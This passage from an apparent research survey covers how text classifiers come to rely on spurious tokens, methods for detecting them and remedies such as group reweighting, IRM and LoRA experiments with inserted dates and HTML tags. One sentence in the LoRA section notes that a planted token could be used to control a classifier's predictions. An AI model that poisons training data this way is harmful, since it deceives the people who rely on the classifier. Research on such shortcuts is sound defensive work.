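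Other edits may exaggerate a model's dependence. To reduce the overlap to two words, GPT-4o has to avoid shared words like "the" and "of", which can mean rewriting most of a sentence. The model may become less confident simply because the new wording is unusual. Comparing these edits with equally heavy rewrites that keep the overlap would show how much of the drop in confidence comes from the unusual wording.

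An edit can also change the correct label by accident. In an audit of 50 accepted NLI edits, a human reviewer found that 45 clearly kept the label and five were borderline, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If a tenth of the edits changed the label, and each of those lowered the model's probability by 50 points, the average shift would be −5 points even if the model used no shortcut. That would pass the −3-point threshold, but it could not explain the shifts of more than 10 points.

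### When the test finds nothing

The only pattern that the test did not confirm for either model has the highest odds ratio, about 10. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model exploits it. This is true in general, but the pattern is a poor example because it occurs in only 1% of contradictions, which left 27 pairs of original and edited texts. BERT's average shift of −7.4 points was larger than the shift for two confirmed patterns, and the pattern failed the test only because this shift was not statistically significant.

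The result is inconclusive. With so few pairs, the test could easily miss a real effect. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that it had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size at a 5% significance level. At the 1% level they require, the chance is only about 15%. Both models had also passed the earlier screening, which means they predicted contradiction too often when the pattern was present.

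The evidence that RoBERTa does not use some patterns that BERT uses is better, though uneven. For "there" or "is" followed by "no" or "none", RoBERTa's average shift over 78 pairs was almost exactly zero. For the other two patterns confirmed only for BERT, RoBERTa's average shift was below 3 points, but these tests used 75 and 47 pairs, so smaller effects remain possible.

The test confirmed no patterns in sentiment classification. Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK on SST-2 and on IMDb film reviews, using one BERT model for each. The statistical filter selected ten patterns per dataset, all of them lists of ordinary sentiment words such as "superb", "excellent" and "stupid". Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDb patterns had enough examples to test. The shifts averaged −0.3 points on SST-2 and −0.7 points on IMDb, and none was significant.

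Ravuru and Srivastava regard this as the correct result, because sentiment words are what the task measures. In places they go further and say that the models have learned to ignore these words, which would be strange for a sentiment classifier and which the test can't show. Since the edit must preserve the sentiment, GPT-4o has to replace "excellent" with other praise, and a good classifier will still label the review positive. A shift near zero therefore shows only that the model does not need that particular word.

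The test never covered words like "Spielberg", so the result also does not show that the models are free of spurious tokens. A rare name is unlikely to reach the editing stage. If one sentence in a thousand mentions Spielberg, a sample of 5,000 contains about five such sentences. Three or four of them fall in the 70% used for discovery, but the filter requires at least five. Even a somewhat more common name would rank low, because frequency counts for a third of the score.

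The editing test measures whether a model depends on a token, but a person still has to judge whether that dependence is a fault. On Civil Comments, the test confirmed all ten patterns for both models when GPT-4o removed them together. Six of the ten contain identity words, and they cover six of the eight identities marked in the data, although GPT-4o never saw those markings. But the largest shift, −66.8 points for BERT, came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are genuine tokens for toxicity that a model should respond to.

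Even so, a language model can propose patterns that counting single words misses. When Ravuru and Srivastava ranked single words in the same comments by pointwise mutual information, the top ten were all insults and included no identity words. Single-word counts also cannot capture a relation between two sentences, such as overlap. A full run on NLI costs under ten dollars in model fees.

### Reading shortcuts from the weights

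Some methods, such as UNMASK's screening stage, need counterexamples from the minority group. If every review with "movie" in the data is negative, the screen has no positive reviews with "movie" to examine.

Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, address this situation with a method called BEE. It uses an existing embedding model, which turns texts and short phrases into vectors that can be compared. On top of this model, they train a linear classifier with one weight vector per label. Each weight vector starts as the embedding of the label's name, such as "offensive", and training moves it towards features that help predict the label, including spurious ones.

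To find those features, they extract frequent phrases from the training texts and use a language model and a dictionary of word relations to remove any that are related to the labels. They then score each remaining phrase *c* for label *k*:

score = wₖ · c − min( w₁ · c, …, wₘ · c )

Here *w₁* to *wₘ* are the trained weight vectors for the *m* labels. With two labels, a phrase gets a high score if it is much closer to one weight vector than to the other. BEE ranks the phrases by score and sets the cut-off where the score curve bends most sharply.

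In notes from chest X-rays, BEE linked the phrases "chest examination" and "chest radiograph" to the label "no finding". Notes on healthy patients often mention the examination itself, while notes on ill patients name the disease. When Păduraru and colleagues wrote a sentence saying that both the examination and the radiograph showed signs of disease, the classifier still labelled it "no finding". Adding "chest examination" to every note had a modest effect on average, lowering the classifier's detection rate for ill patients by 2.2 percentage points.

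To test BEE without counterexamples, the researchers removed the minority groups from the Civil Comments training data. A linear classifier trained on the rest had a worst-group accuracy of 18.6%. They then added a penalty that discouraged the classifier from linking certain phrases to either label. With phrases chosen by BEE, worst-group accuracy rose to 31.3%, but with random phrases from the same filtered list it was only 19.1%. BEE had evidently found phrases that affected the classifier's accuracy, though 31.3% is still very low.

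The phrases are less convincing as examples of spurious tokens. Those for offensive comments include "hypocrisy", "troll" and "hate", which people often use to attack others. The filter should remove phrases related to the label, but it evidently leaves some in. The score also depends on where the weights end up, not how far they moved, so a phrase that was already close to "offensive" before training can rank highly.

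BEE examines a linear classifier on fixed embeddings, which may differ from the fully fine-tuned model a developer wants to check. Păduraru and colleagues showed that shortcuts found with BEE also mislead fully trained image classifiers, but they tested only linear classifiers on text. Inspecting a classifier's inputs can also reveal cues that are not single words. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues used interpretable features from inside a language model and found that instructions about academic formatting were correlated with one label in their training data.

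The choice of method depends largely on what data and models a developer has.

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Matching (Wang and Culotta) | hand-labelled words and many sentences with similar contexts | rare words, and words like "not" whose effect depends on the rest of the sentence |
| Comparison across datasets (Wang and colleagues) | a second dataset for the same task, and access to the model's attention or gradients | correlations that both datasets share |
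| Spurious score (Chew and colleagues) | the model before and after fine-tuning | shortcuts in the classification head that leave a word's neighbours unchanged |
| UNMASK (Ravuru and Srivastava) | labelled texts and two capable language models | rare tokens, and features such as topic or style that a line of code cannot identify |
| BEE (Păduraru and colleagues) | an embedding model that can represent texts, phrases and label names together | phrases missing from the extracted list, and details that the embeddings do not preserve |

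## Reducing a classifier's reliance on spurious tokens

Methods for reducing a classifier's reliance on spurious tokens differ mainly in what a developer must know or have beforehand. Deleting a spurious word requires knowing the word, and balancing the data requires knowing which examples contain it. Other methods require only training texts from several sources, or only the pretrained model.

### Deleting the words

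The simplest remedy is to delete the spurious words from every training text. This worked well in a 2025 experiment with biographies of nurses and professors, where gender matched profession perfectly in the training data. A linear classifier trained on a small language model's vectors for these biographies was 63% accurate when gender and profession were unrelated, while one trained on unbiased biographies reached 93%. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training data raised accuracy to 86.5% with vectors from the same layer, and to 93.7% with vectors from an earlier layer. The earlier-layer classifier was 89.2% accurate on its worst group.

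Other researchers had used this task to test a much more elaborate method, which finds interpretable features inside the model and switches off the ones related to gender. That method also reached 93%, so the task is evidently too easy to show whether it has any advantage over deleting a few words.

Biographies are unusually well suited to deletion because a short list of pronouns and titles carries most of the information about gender, while many other words indicate the profession. In film reviews, deleting "Spielberg" leaves the titles of his films and the names of his characters, which may correlate with praise just as strongly. Deletion also requires a reliable list of spurious words. When Wang and Culotta deleted suspect words from their review classifiers, the classifiers did better on the minority group, but their AUC on the majority group fell by about 0.20.

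### Rewriting examples

A developer can also keep the spurious words and add texts in which they occur with the other label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowdworkers to write such texts for *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). The workers revised film reviews so that the opposite label applied, keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. For example, one worker changed "thoroughly captivating" to "thoroughly mind numbing".

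These edits usually leave the director, actors and genre unchanged. Suppose a dataset has 100 sentences that mention Spielberg, 92 of them positive. If workers rewrite every sentence to reverse its sentiment but keep the name, the combined data have 100 positive and 100 negative sentences with "Spielberg". The name then no longer predicts the label, and nobody has to identify it as spurious beforehand.

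Kaushik and colleagues ended up with 2,440 pairs of original and revised reviews. The table gives the accuracy of a recurrent neural network, an older design than BERT.

| Training data | Original reviews | Revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Revised | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

BERT did better on the revised reviews, but its accuracy on NLI fell by more than 30 points when workers had revised the premise. Training on both the original and revised text largely prevented this drop. Workers took about five minutes to revise a review and four to revise an NLI sentence, and the whole study cost $10,778.

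The method removes a word's correlation with the label only if the editors leave that word unchanged. Editors often changed numerical ratings, for instance from 3 stars to 8, so ratings still predict the label in the combined data. Pezeshkpour and colleagues regard ratings as artifacts, so they would have to deal with ratings separately.

Later results with NLI were disappointing. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that adding rewritten examples helped models on other datasets, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary examples. The rewrites sometimes made models worse on examples designed to be difficult. If rewriting an example takes as long as writing a new one, there is little reason to collect rewrites as training data.

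Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. In one example, the premise describes a woman next to her two children, who are eating pizza. A worker turns an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Every other word in the hypothesis, including "two", now occurs once with each label. Because only the verb distinguishes the labels, a model trained on this pair may not learn to check the number, and so may miss the contradiction in "the three children are eating something".

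Genuine words that were not edited therefore look just like spurious ones. Joshi and He prove that, for a simple linear model, training on such edits can be worse than training on none if the edited features carry too little of the genuine evidence.

They then tested this with RoBERTa. Each training set had 1,400 NLI examples, either all ordinary or made up of 700 originals and 700 edits of a single kind. The columns give accuracy on examples that editors had changed in different ways.

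| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Edits that replace phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on edits that replaced or inserted words raised accuracy on the same kind of edit but lowered it on the others. Training on replaced phrases worked better, probably because that category is broad and overlaps with the others. Results were also better on BoolQ, where training on replaced words raised accuracy on examples with changed quantities from 61.0% to 70.8%. With training sets of the same size, more varied edits led to higher accuracy on MultiNLI.

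Editors, like the crowdworkers who wrote the original hypotheses, have habits. Joshi and He found that rewriting the NLI data strengthened the correlations of word overlap and negation with the label.

Machine-written examples can be more varied. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classifiers on both familiar and new data, and in some settings worked better than training on human rewrites. But rewrites that change more of the text are less controlled comparisons. For example, a rewrite that changes the actors along with the verdict no longer breaks the link between their names and the label.

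### Balancing the data

If the developer knows which examples contain the spurious token, the simplest way to break the correlation is to discard some of them. For example, 92 positive and 8 negative sentences about Spielberg can be balanced by keeping 8 of each and discarding the other 84. Giving each negative sentence 11.5 times the weight of a positive one balances them without discarding any. With either method, the classifier still has only eight negative sentences about Spielberg to learn from. Neither method works if the correlation is perfect, because there are no counterexamples to keep or weight.

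Discarding sentences also changes the counts of the other words in them. If many of the 84 discarded sentences mention "adventure", that word becomes less common in positive texts and may start to predict a negative label. This is part of the difficulty with balancing by hand that Schwartz and Stanovsky discuss. Balancing every word would avoid having to choose which words to balance, but it would also remove the evidence in "amazing".

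Fazla and Hashemi choose a subset of the training data without knowing which group each example belongs to. They first train a network that gives more and more weight to the examples it finds easiest, so that it relies on the shortcut. A second network learns what the first one misses. They use the losses of both networks to pick examples that represent easy and hard cases of each feature. On a dataset of bird pictures, an ordinary classifier trained on 10% of the data chosen this way was 11.3 points more accurate on the worst group than one trained on all of it. Text may behave differently, because every picture has a background, while most reviews do not contain a particular spurious word such as "Spielberg".

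### Changing the training objective

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, keeps all the data but replaces the average loss with the loss on the worst group:

worst-group loss = max over groups g of (average loss on the examples in g)

A classifier that sees only the name "Spielberg" would minimise its average loss by giving "positive" a probability of 0.92. Its loss would then be 0.08 on the positive sentences and 2.53 on the negative ones, for an average of 0.28. Group DRO would instead minimise the loss on the worse group, which leads to a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69 on both groups. This raises the average loss from 0.28 to 0.69, but the name no longer influences the prediction.

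The developer has to label every training example by group, which is expensive and requires knowing the shortcut. A large network can also memorise its training set, which brings the loss close to zero in every group. There is then almost no error left to correct during training unless the developer limits how closely the network fits the data.

Just Train Twice (JTT) guesses which examples to emphasize instead of using group labels. The developer trains an ordinary classifier for a few passes, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second classifier on data in which those examples occur more often. If the first classifier has learned to rely on "Spielberg", its errors will include the hostile reviews of his films. They will also include mislabelled and unusually difficult texts, so the second classifier will be trained more on those too.

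A product of experts also trains two models, but it uses the first one differently. A small "bias-only" model sees nothing but the shortcut features, such as whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. During training, the main model's probabilities are multiplied by those of the bias-only model:

P(label) ∝ P_main(label) × P_bias(label)

The loss depends on this product. Suppose the bias-only model gives "positive" a probability of 0.92 for any sentence with "Spielberg". If the main model gives each label 0.5, the product is also 0.92, so learning the name would do little to reduce the loss on positive sentences. On a negative sentence, the product gives the correct label only 0.08. To raise that to 0.5, the main model must give "negative" a probability of 0.92 using evidence from the rest of the sentence. The developer discards the bias-only model at test time.

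### A comparison on toxicity and inference

In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava compared several of these remedies on BERT and RoBERTa. They used patterns that UNMASK had found, such as the presence of a negation word or a religious term, to divide the training data into groups automatically. One remedy was deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the classification head on balanced groups.

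The table gives worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments and overall accuracy on HANS, where a hypothesis can reuse the premise's words without following from it. DFR's figures on HANS come from a separate test that used the penalty from the original method.

| Method | Civil Comments, BERT | Civil Comments, RoBERTa | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.0% | 55.7% | 52.4% | 74.5% |
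| DFR | 71.8% | 72.1% | 51.3% | 75.1% |
| Whole model tuned on balanced groups | 67.0% | 71.8% | 56.8% | 76.7% |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 64.9% | 63.8% | 78.0% |
| Product of experts with reweighted groups | 64.7% | 61.8% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| Just Train Twice | not tested | not tested | 58.2% | 72.5% |

DFR worked best on toxicity but barely helped on HANS, where the product of experts did best despite gaining much less on toxicity. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the tasks have different kinds of shortcut. In Civil Comments, identity words mostly push the classifier towards one label, "toxic", and the frozen network already separates toxic from harmless comments well, so new weights in the head can correct most of the error. In NLI, the shortcuts point to all three labels and involve relations between two sentences. To recognise that "The nurse thanked the lawyer" does not follow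 from "The lawyer thanked the nurse", a model has to represent who thanked whom. A new head cannot supply that information if the final vector lacks it, but a product of experts trains the whole network, which can learn to represent it.

Freezing the network may partly explain DFR's failure, but it cannot be the only reason. Tuning all of BERT on the same balanced groups raised its HANS score by only 4.4 points, compared with 12.6 for the reweighted product of experts.

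The proportions of the labels may also matter. Only about 8% of the original comments are toxic, but DFR's balanced groups contain equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. A head trained on equal numbers will classify more comments as toxic, however it weights identity words. That helps BERT's worst group, toxic comments that mention Christians. In MultiNLI the three labels are already about equally common, so DFR has no such advantage there.

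Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, balanced only the labels on Civil Comments and raised worst-group accuracy from 53.3% to 58.1%. Their models were not pretrained, so the size of the effect may differ for BERT, but the result suggests that some of DFR's 12.9-point gain is unrelated to identity words.

Even the best result on HANS leaves most of the problem unsolved. With the reweighted product of experts, BERT's accuracy on non-entailments rose from 9.5% to 55.5% when the hypothesis rearranged words from the premise, but only from 1.4% to 19.3% when the hypothesis was a continuous part of the premise, as with the premise "The doctor near the actor danced" and the hypothesis "The actor danced". The gain on rearranged words also varied greatly between training runs.

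JTT was less dependable, raising BERT's accuracy on HANS by 5.8 points but lowering RoBERTa's by 2.0. Ravuru and Srivastava left it out of the toxicity comparison because BERT misclassified only about 3% of the examples, too few for JTT's second stage to work. DFR's results varied with the random seed. With the original penalty, BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% in three otherwise identical runs.

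The automatically found groups were good enough to replace hand-made ones. With them, DFR reached 71.8% on Civil Comments, slightly more than the 70.1% it had reached in earlier work with hand-labelled identity groups. When Ravuru and Srivastava instead formed the groups from the ten single words most strongly associated with a label, DFR reached only 64.8%, because all ten were insults.

Reducing a classifier's reliance on identity words can make it worse at catching toxic comments. With the product of experts, UNMASK's patterns gave higher accuracy than simpler lists of patterns on all eight groups of harmless comments, but lower accuracy on all eight groups of toxic ones. The classifier wrongly flagged fewer comments that mention Black or gay people, but missed more attacks on them. Which error matters more depends on what moderators do with flagged comments.

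### Comparing several sources

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) does not require anyone to name the shortcut. The developer needs training data from at least two environments, such as different websites or years, and the strength of the spurious correlation has to differ between them. IRM looks for a representation Φ of the text on which one classifier *w* is the best possible in every environment at once:

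minimise over Φ and w: R₁(w∘Φ) + R₂(w∘Φ)

subject to: w minimises R₁(w∘Φ) and also minimises R₂(w∘Φ)

R₁ and R₂ are the average losses in the two environments. This problem is too hard to solve directly, so in practice researchers use a penalty. Φ now produces the classifier's scores, and *w* is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies them:

total = Σ over environments e of [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

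The derivative shows whether scaling all the scores up or down would reduce the loss in one environment. If it is zero in every environment, the scores are already on the best scale for each one. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Comparing a word's accuracy across sources can expose a shortcut that pooling the data hides. Suppose a spurious word predicts the label correctly in 70% of the texts from one website and 90% of those from another, while a genuine word does so in 80% of the texts from both. If the data contain equal numbers of texts from each website, both words are 80% accurate overall. A classifier that uses only one of them then has the same loss whichever it uses, so ERM does not favor either.

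The best classifier based on the spurious word gives that word's label a probability of 0.8. This is too high for the first website and too low for the second, so the derivatives are 0.14 and −0.14. Both derivatives are zero for the classifier based on the genuine word. With λ at 100, the penalty adds 3.8 to the spurious classifier's total loss of 1.0 and nothing to the loss of the classifier based on the genuine word.

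In 2026, Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on three tasks and three ways a cue can come to correlate with a label. The cue's strength differed between two environments in the training data, and the correlation was reversed in the test data. The table gives test accuracy for ordinary training, then for IRM.

| Source of the correlation | Helpful or unhelpful review | News topic | Thriller or romance |
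|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated feature | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection bias | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

The gains range from 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data like the training data, IRM was less accurate than ordinary training in all nine settings, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. Whether IRM is worth using depends on how likely the correlation is to reverse. For thrillers and romances with a label-generated cue, IRM is more accurate overall if at least 4% of future texts come from the reversed population. For news topics with selection bias, the threshold is 36%.

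IRM also helped with correlations involving real words. On biographies with reversed gender patterns, average accuracy across ten pairs of professions rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. Accuracy for the attorney and paralegal pair rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance.

The trade-off was worse for the planted actors' names. With λ at 100, the difference in accuracy between reviews with a helpful name and reviews with a misleading one fell from 29.6 points to 5.5, but accuracy on the original reviews also fell, from 75.9% to 71.6%. A weaker penalty, with λ at 10, kept overall accuracy slightly above that of ordinary training but left most of the dependence on the names.

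These experiments tested IRM under favourable conditions. Grunenwald and colleagues built the environments so that the shortcut was the main difference between them, and they chose λ by its accuracy on out-of-distribution data, which a developer would not normally have. Every value they tried did better than ordinary training in most conditions with label-generated cues and selection bias. In the results of the λ search, however, ordinary training did better in every condition with confounding, which is hard to reconcile with the gains in the table. IRM can also hurt when there is little reliance on the shortcut to reduce. With clean labels, the ordinary news classifier hardly used the label-generated cue and scored 80.7%, while IRM with λ at 100 scored 73.3%.

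Unlike the linear head they trained, a fully fine-tuned model may also be able to fit every environment so closely that the derivatives vanish. The penalty would then no longer discourage the shortcut.

Earlier tests of IRM with ready-made environments were mostly negative. Grunenwald and colleagues recount that the WILDS benchmarks showed no consistent advantage for IRM over ordinary training. In 2021, Dranker and colleagues found little benefit when they used the genres of MultiNLI as environments, but better results when they constructed environments that differed in a known bias. This fits the theory, since two genres written by crowdworkers with the same habits may share the same shortcuts. But a developer has to know roughly what the shortcut is to construct suitable environments, which removes much of IRM's appeal.

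### Staying close to the pretrained model

A pretrained model has not seen the task's labels, so it cannot have learned that "movie" predicts a bad review in one particular dataset. Chew and colleagues use this fact in NFL ("doN't Forget your Language"), a family of methods that limit how much fine-tuning can change the model. None of them requires a list of words, group labels or a second source of data.

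The family has four members:

- **Frozen model.** Only the classification head is trained.
- **Constrained outputs.** The loss includes the cosine distance between each token's current vector and its vector in the pretrained model.
- **Constrained parameters.** The loss includes the squared change in every parameter, Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)², where θᵢ⁰ is the pretrained value.
- **Prompt tuning.** The pretrained parameters stay fixed, but training adjusts the head and a set of extra vectors that steer the model's processing of the text.

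The table compares biased accuracy with robust accuracy. Biased accuracy is the accuracy on data where "book", "movie" and "people" each occur with only one label, and robust accuracy is the accuracy on unfiltered texts that contain one of these words.

| Method | Reviews, biased | Reviews, robust | Comments, biased | Comments, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% | 86.5% | 50.3% |
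| Frozen model | 89.5% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| Constrained outputs | 92.9% | 85.7% | 78.9% | 73.4% |
| Constrained parameters | 95.3% | 91.3% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| Prompt tuning | 94.2% | 92.9% | 82.5% | 78.2% |

On reviews, constraining the parameters lowered biased accuracy by only 0.4 points and raised robust accuracy by 38 points. On comments, it came within 1.3 points of a model trained on unfiltered data. Both this method and prompt tuning did better than DFR, even though DFR had access to unfiltered examples.

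The weight of the penalty has to be tuned for each task, and Chew and colleagues searched values from 1 to 20,000. A larger weight tends to lower biased accuracy and raise robust accuracy. A developer who has only the biased data can measure only the drop in biased accuracy, and will be tempted to choose too small a weight.

The methods also protect only against correlations that arise in fine-tuning. If the pretraining text already links "muslim" with hostility, staying close to the pretrained model preserves the link. This may be why Chew and colleagues found smaller gaps between biased and robust accuracy in models with better initial representations. Since "book", "movie" and "people" are common words that the model represents well, it is also unclear how much NFL would help with a rare name like "Spielberg", which it represented poorly to begin with.

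### Modelling the whole text

All the remedies so far train a model to predict the label from the text. Li and colleagues reverse the direction. A generative classifier learns how likely each text is given its label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) · P(y)

They place a special token for the label at the start of each training text and train a small language model to predict the words that follow. To classify a new text, they run the model once with each label token. The score of a label is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the words:

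log P(x | y) = log P(x₁ | y) + log P(x₂ | x₁, y) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁, y)

This counteracts gradient starvation, because even when "Spielberg" is enough to predict the label, the generative model still has to predict all the other words. Li and colleagues found that on Civil Comments, the gradients from majority examples quickly shrank towards zero in the ordinary classifier but stayed about the same size throughout training in the generative one.

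Worst-group accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 53.3% for ordinary training and 55.6% for Just Train Twice (JTT), but average accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. A classifier that labeled every comment harmless would be about 92% accurate on average.

A generative classifier still uses the spurious word. If "Spielberg" is 11.5 times as common in positive sentences as in negative ones, the classifier adds log 11.5, or 2.4, to the evidence for a positive label when the word appears. In the earlier example with one genuine and one spurious word, it would give each word the same weight that ordinary training eventually gives it, so it would also predict the spurious word's label whenever the two words indicate different labels.

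The advantage appears when the genuine evidence is strong but ordinary training does not fully use it. Li and colleagues show this with artificial data in which a genuine feature averages +1 for one label and −1 for the other. When the feature varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.15, a simple generative classifier put almost no weight on the spurious feature. The classifier did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and minority examples when they raised the standard deviation to 0.6. Toxic language is varied and often indirect, which may be one reason for the poor average accuracy on Civil Comments.

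### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Most of these remedies make a classifier less accurate on data like its training data, and some of that loss is unavoidable. In the two-word example, the accuracy of a classifier that learns to ignore the spurious word must fall from 95% to 80% on the training distribution, because the word really does correlate with the label there. But the same drop could also mean that the classifier has stopped using something it needs, and accuracy alone does not distinguish the two cases.

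Ravuru and Srivastava show how large the second kind of loss can be. They applied several remedies to an IMDb sentiment classifier as if words like "excellent" and "stupid" were spurious. DFR lowered accuracy only slightly, from 92.1% to 91.9%. LEACE, which removes the directions associated with chosen features from the model's internal vectors, lowered it to 72.2% and reduced accuracy on tweets from 79.0% to 62.8%.

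Using LEACE to erase word overlap and negation from BERT's vectors for NLI lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by about 15 points. On HANS, the model became much better at recognising non-entailments, but its accuracy on entailments fell from over 97% to 72%. Word overlap does not prove entailment, but erasing it removes information the model needs to compare two sentences.

The same problem arises in sentiment classification with "not", which annotators confirmed as a spurious token in SST-2. If a developer deletes it from the training data, "not a good film" becomes "a good film" with a negative label, and the classifier learns to associate "good" with bad reviews. A safer remedy is to add positive examples, such as "not a bad film" and "not a dull moment", until "not" occurs equally often with each label. The word alone then does not predict the label, so the classifier has to use the words around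 it.

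## Spurious tokens in fine-tuned and prompted large language models

Fine-tuned models can learn a new shortcut from their labelled examples, whatever they learned before. The evidence does not support the idea that larger models rely less on spurious tokens after fine-tuning because pretraining has already taught them a great deal about language. Prompting a model with an instruction and a text leaves its parameters unchanged, so any shortcut must come from earlier training or from the prompt.

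The fine-tuning experiments below cover models from 22 million to 70 billion parameters. The main study of prompted models covers four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and four hosted ones whose sizes it does not give.

### Low-rank adaptation

Updating every parameter of a model with billions of them takes a lot of memory, so many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights. For each weight matrix W₀ that the developer wants to adapt, it trains two small matrices, B and A, and the model then uses

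W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, then B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r* is the adapter's rank. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-1 adapter for it has 8,192 and a rank-64 adapter has about 524,000. At rank 1, the adapter can respond to only one direction of the incoming vector, so it can learn few new rules.

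A shortcut may need very little room. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the LoRA update as a sum of contributions from the training examples, each with a task part *T* and a shortcut part *S*:

ΔW ∝ (T₁ + S₁) + (T₂ + S₂) + … + (Tₙ + Sₙ)

This split is a modelling assumption. If it holds, a cue that looks much the same in thousands of texts should contribute in nearly the same direction each time, so its contributions add up. Praise takes many forms, so its contributions vary more in direction.

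### One inserted token

Mateos Salles and colleagues tested LoRA on five models, from a 22-million-parameter embedding model to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They used four datasets: film reviews from IMDb, financial sentences, common-sense questions with five possible answers, and biographies from 28 professions. In each run they inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into training texts with one particular label.

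In the simplest case, every training text in one class contained a date and no other training text did. The researchers then added a date to all 25,000 test reviews and counted how many a rank-64 model assigned to each class.

| Model | Reviews assigned to class 0 | Reviews assigned to class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Trained with a date in every class 0 text | 24,686 | 314 |
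| Trained with a date in every class 1 text | 512 | 24,488 |

Half of the IMDb test reviews are positive, so a model that assigns 24,686 of them to one class must have an accuracy between 48.7% and 51.3%. Chew and colleagues produced the same drop to chance accuracy with "book" and "movie", which were also perfectly correlated with the labels.

Such a token can get into the data by accident. *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026) points out that text from the web often contains leftover HTML and inconsistent formatting. If a company's complaints come from a web form that adds a date, and its praise comes from emails, the presence of the date will predict the label. Someone with access to the training data could also plant a token deliberately to control the classifier's predictions later, and training would work the same way.

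### Why clean accuracy can hide the dependence

In most of their runs, Mateos Salles and colleagues inserted tokens into only half of the texts in the chosen class. They then compared accuracy on clean test texts and on test texts with tokens inserted the same way. With one inserted token per text, accuracy on the clean texts barely changed as they raised the rank of the smallest model's adapter, but accuracy on the texts with inserted tokens rose sharply.

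Suppose the training data have 12,500 positive and 12,500 negative reviews, and half of the positive ones contain a date. The model can label those 6,250 reviews by the date alone, but it still has to learn about sentiment to separate the other 6,250 positive reviews from the negative ones. A clean test measures only how well the model classifies by sentiment, so the developer sees a normal score however strongly the model responds to dates.

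The gap between the two accuracies is the main measure in these experiments, but its size is easy to misread. The token can change predictions only for the texts that contain it, so with *K* classes and a token in a share *p* of one class,

gap = (p/K) · (accuracy on those texts with the token − accuracy on them without it)

The gap cannot exceed 25 points when there are two classes and *p* is one half. For the common-sense questions, which have five possible answers, the limit is about 10 points, and several of the smaller models reached it. These models must have chosen the answer associated with the token almost always when the token was present and almost never when it was absent.

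A model can also depend completely on a token and still show only a small gap. If it already labels 96% of the affected reviews correctly without the token, a token that fixes every remaining error adds only one point. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had gaps of only 0.8 to 1.0 points on IMDb, even when the inserted tokens made up 10% of each affected text, but gaps this small do not rule out such dependence. A better test is to put the token into texts of the other class, where following it leads to errors.

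### The effect of rank

The effect of rank depended on how much text the researchers inserted. The table gives the gaps, in percentage points, for a 335-million-parameter model on IMDb.

| Inserted tokens | One per text, rank 1 | One per text, rank 64 | 10% of the text, rank 1 | 10% of the text, rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country names | 0.7 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| HTML tags | 0.7 | 2.8 | 9.9 | 4.3 |
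| Dates | 4.2 | 3.6 | 11.5 | 4.0 |

With light insertion, a higher rank increased the gap for country names and HTML tags, but not for dates. With heavy insertion, it reduced the gap for all three. Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that a low rank protects a model from weak cues by limiting what it can memorise, while a high rank helps it learn the task when cues are strong.

The second half of this explanation may overstate the benefit of a high rank. As a model gets better at the task, it makes fewer errors that relying on the token could correct, so its gap shrinks even if it relies on the token as much as before. Low-rank adapters may also learn the task more slowly. With heavy insertion, the smallest model's gap at rank 1 was 20.1 points after 500 training steps, 7.0 after 5,000 and 5.3 after 30,000. At rank 64 it was 7.0, 4.3 and 4.3 after the same numbers of steps, so most of the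 difference between the ranks disappeared with longer training.

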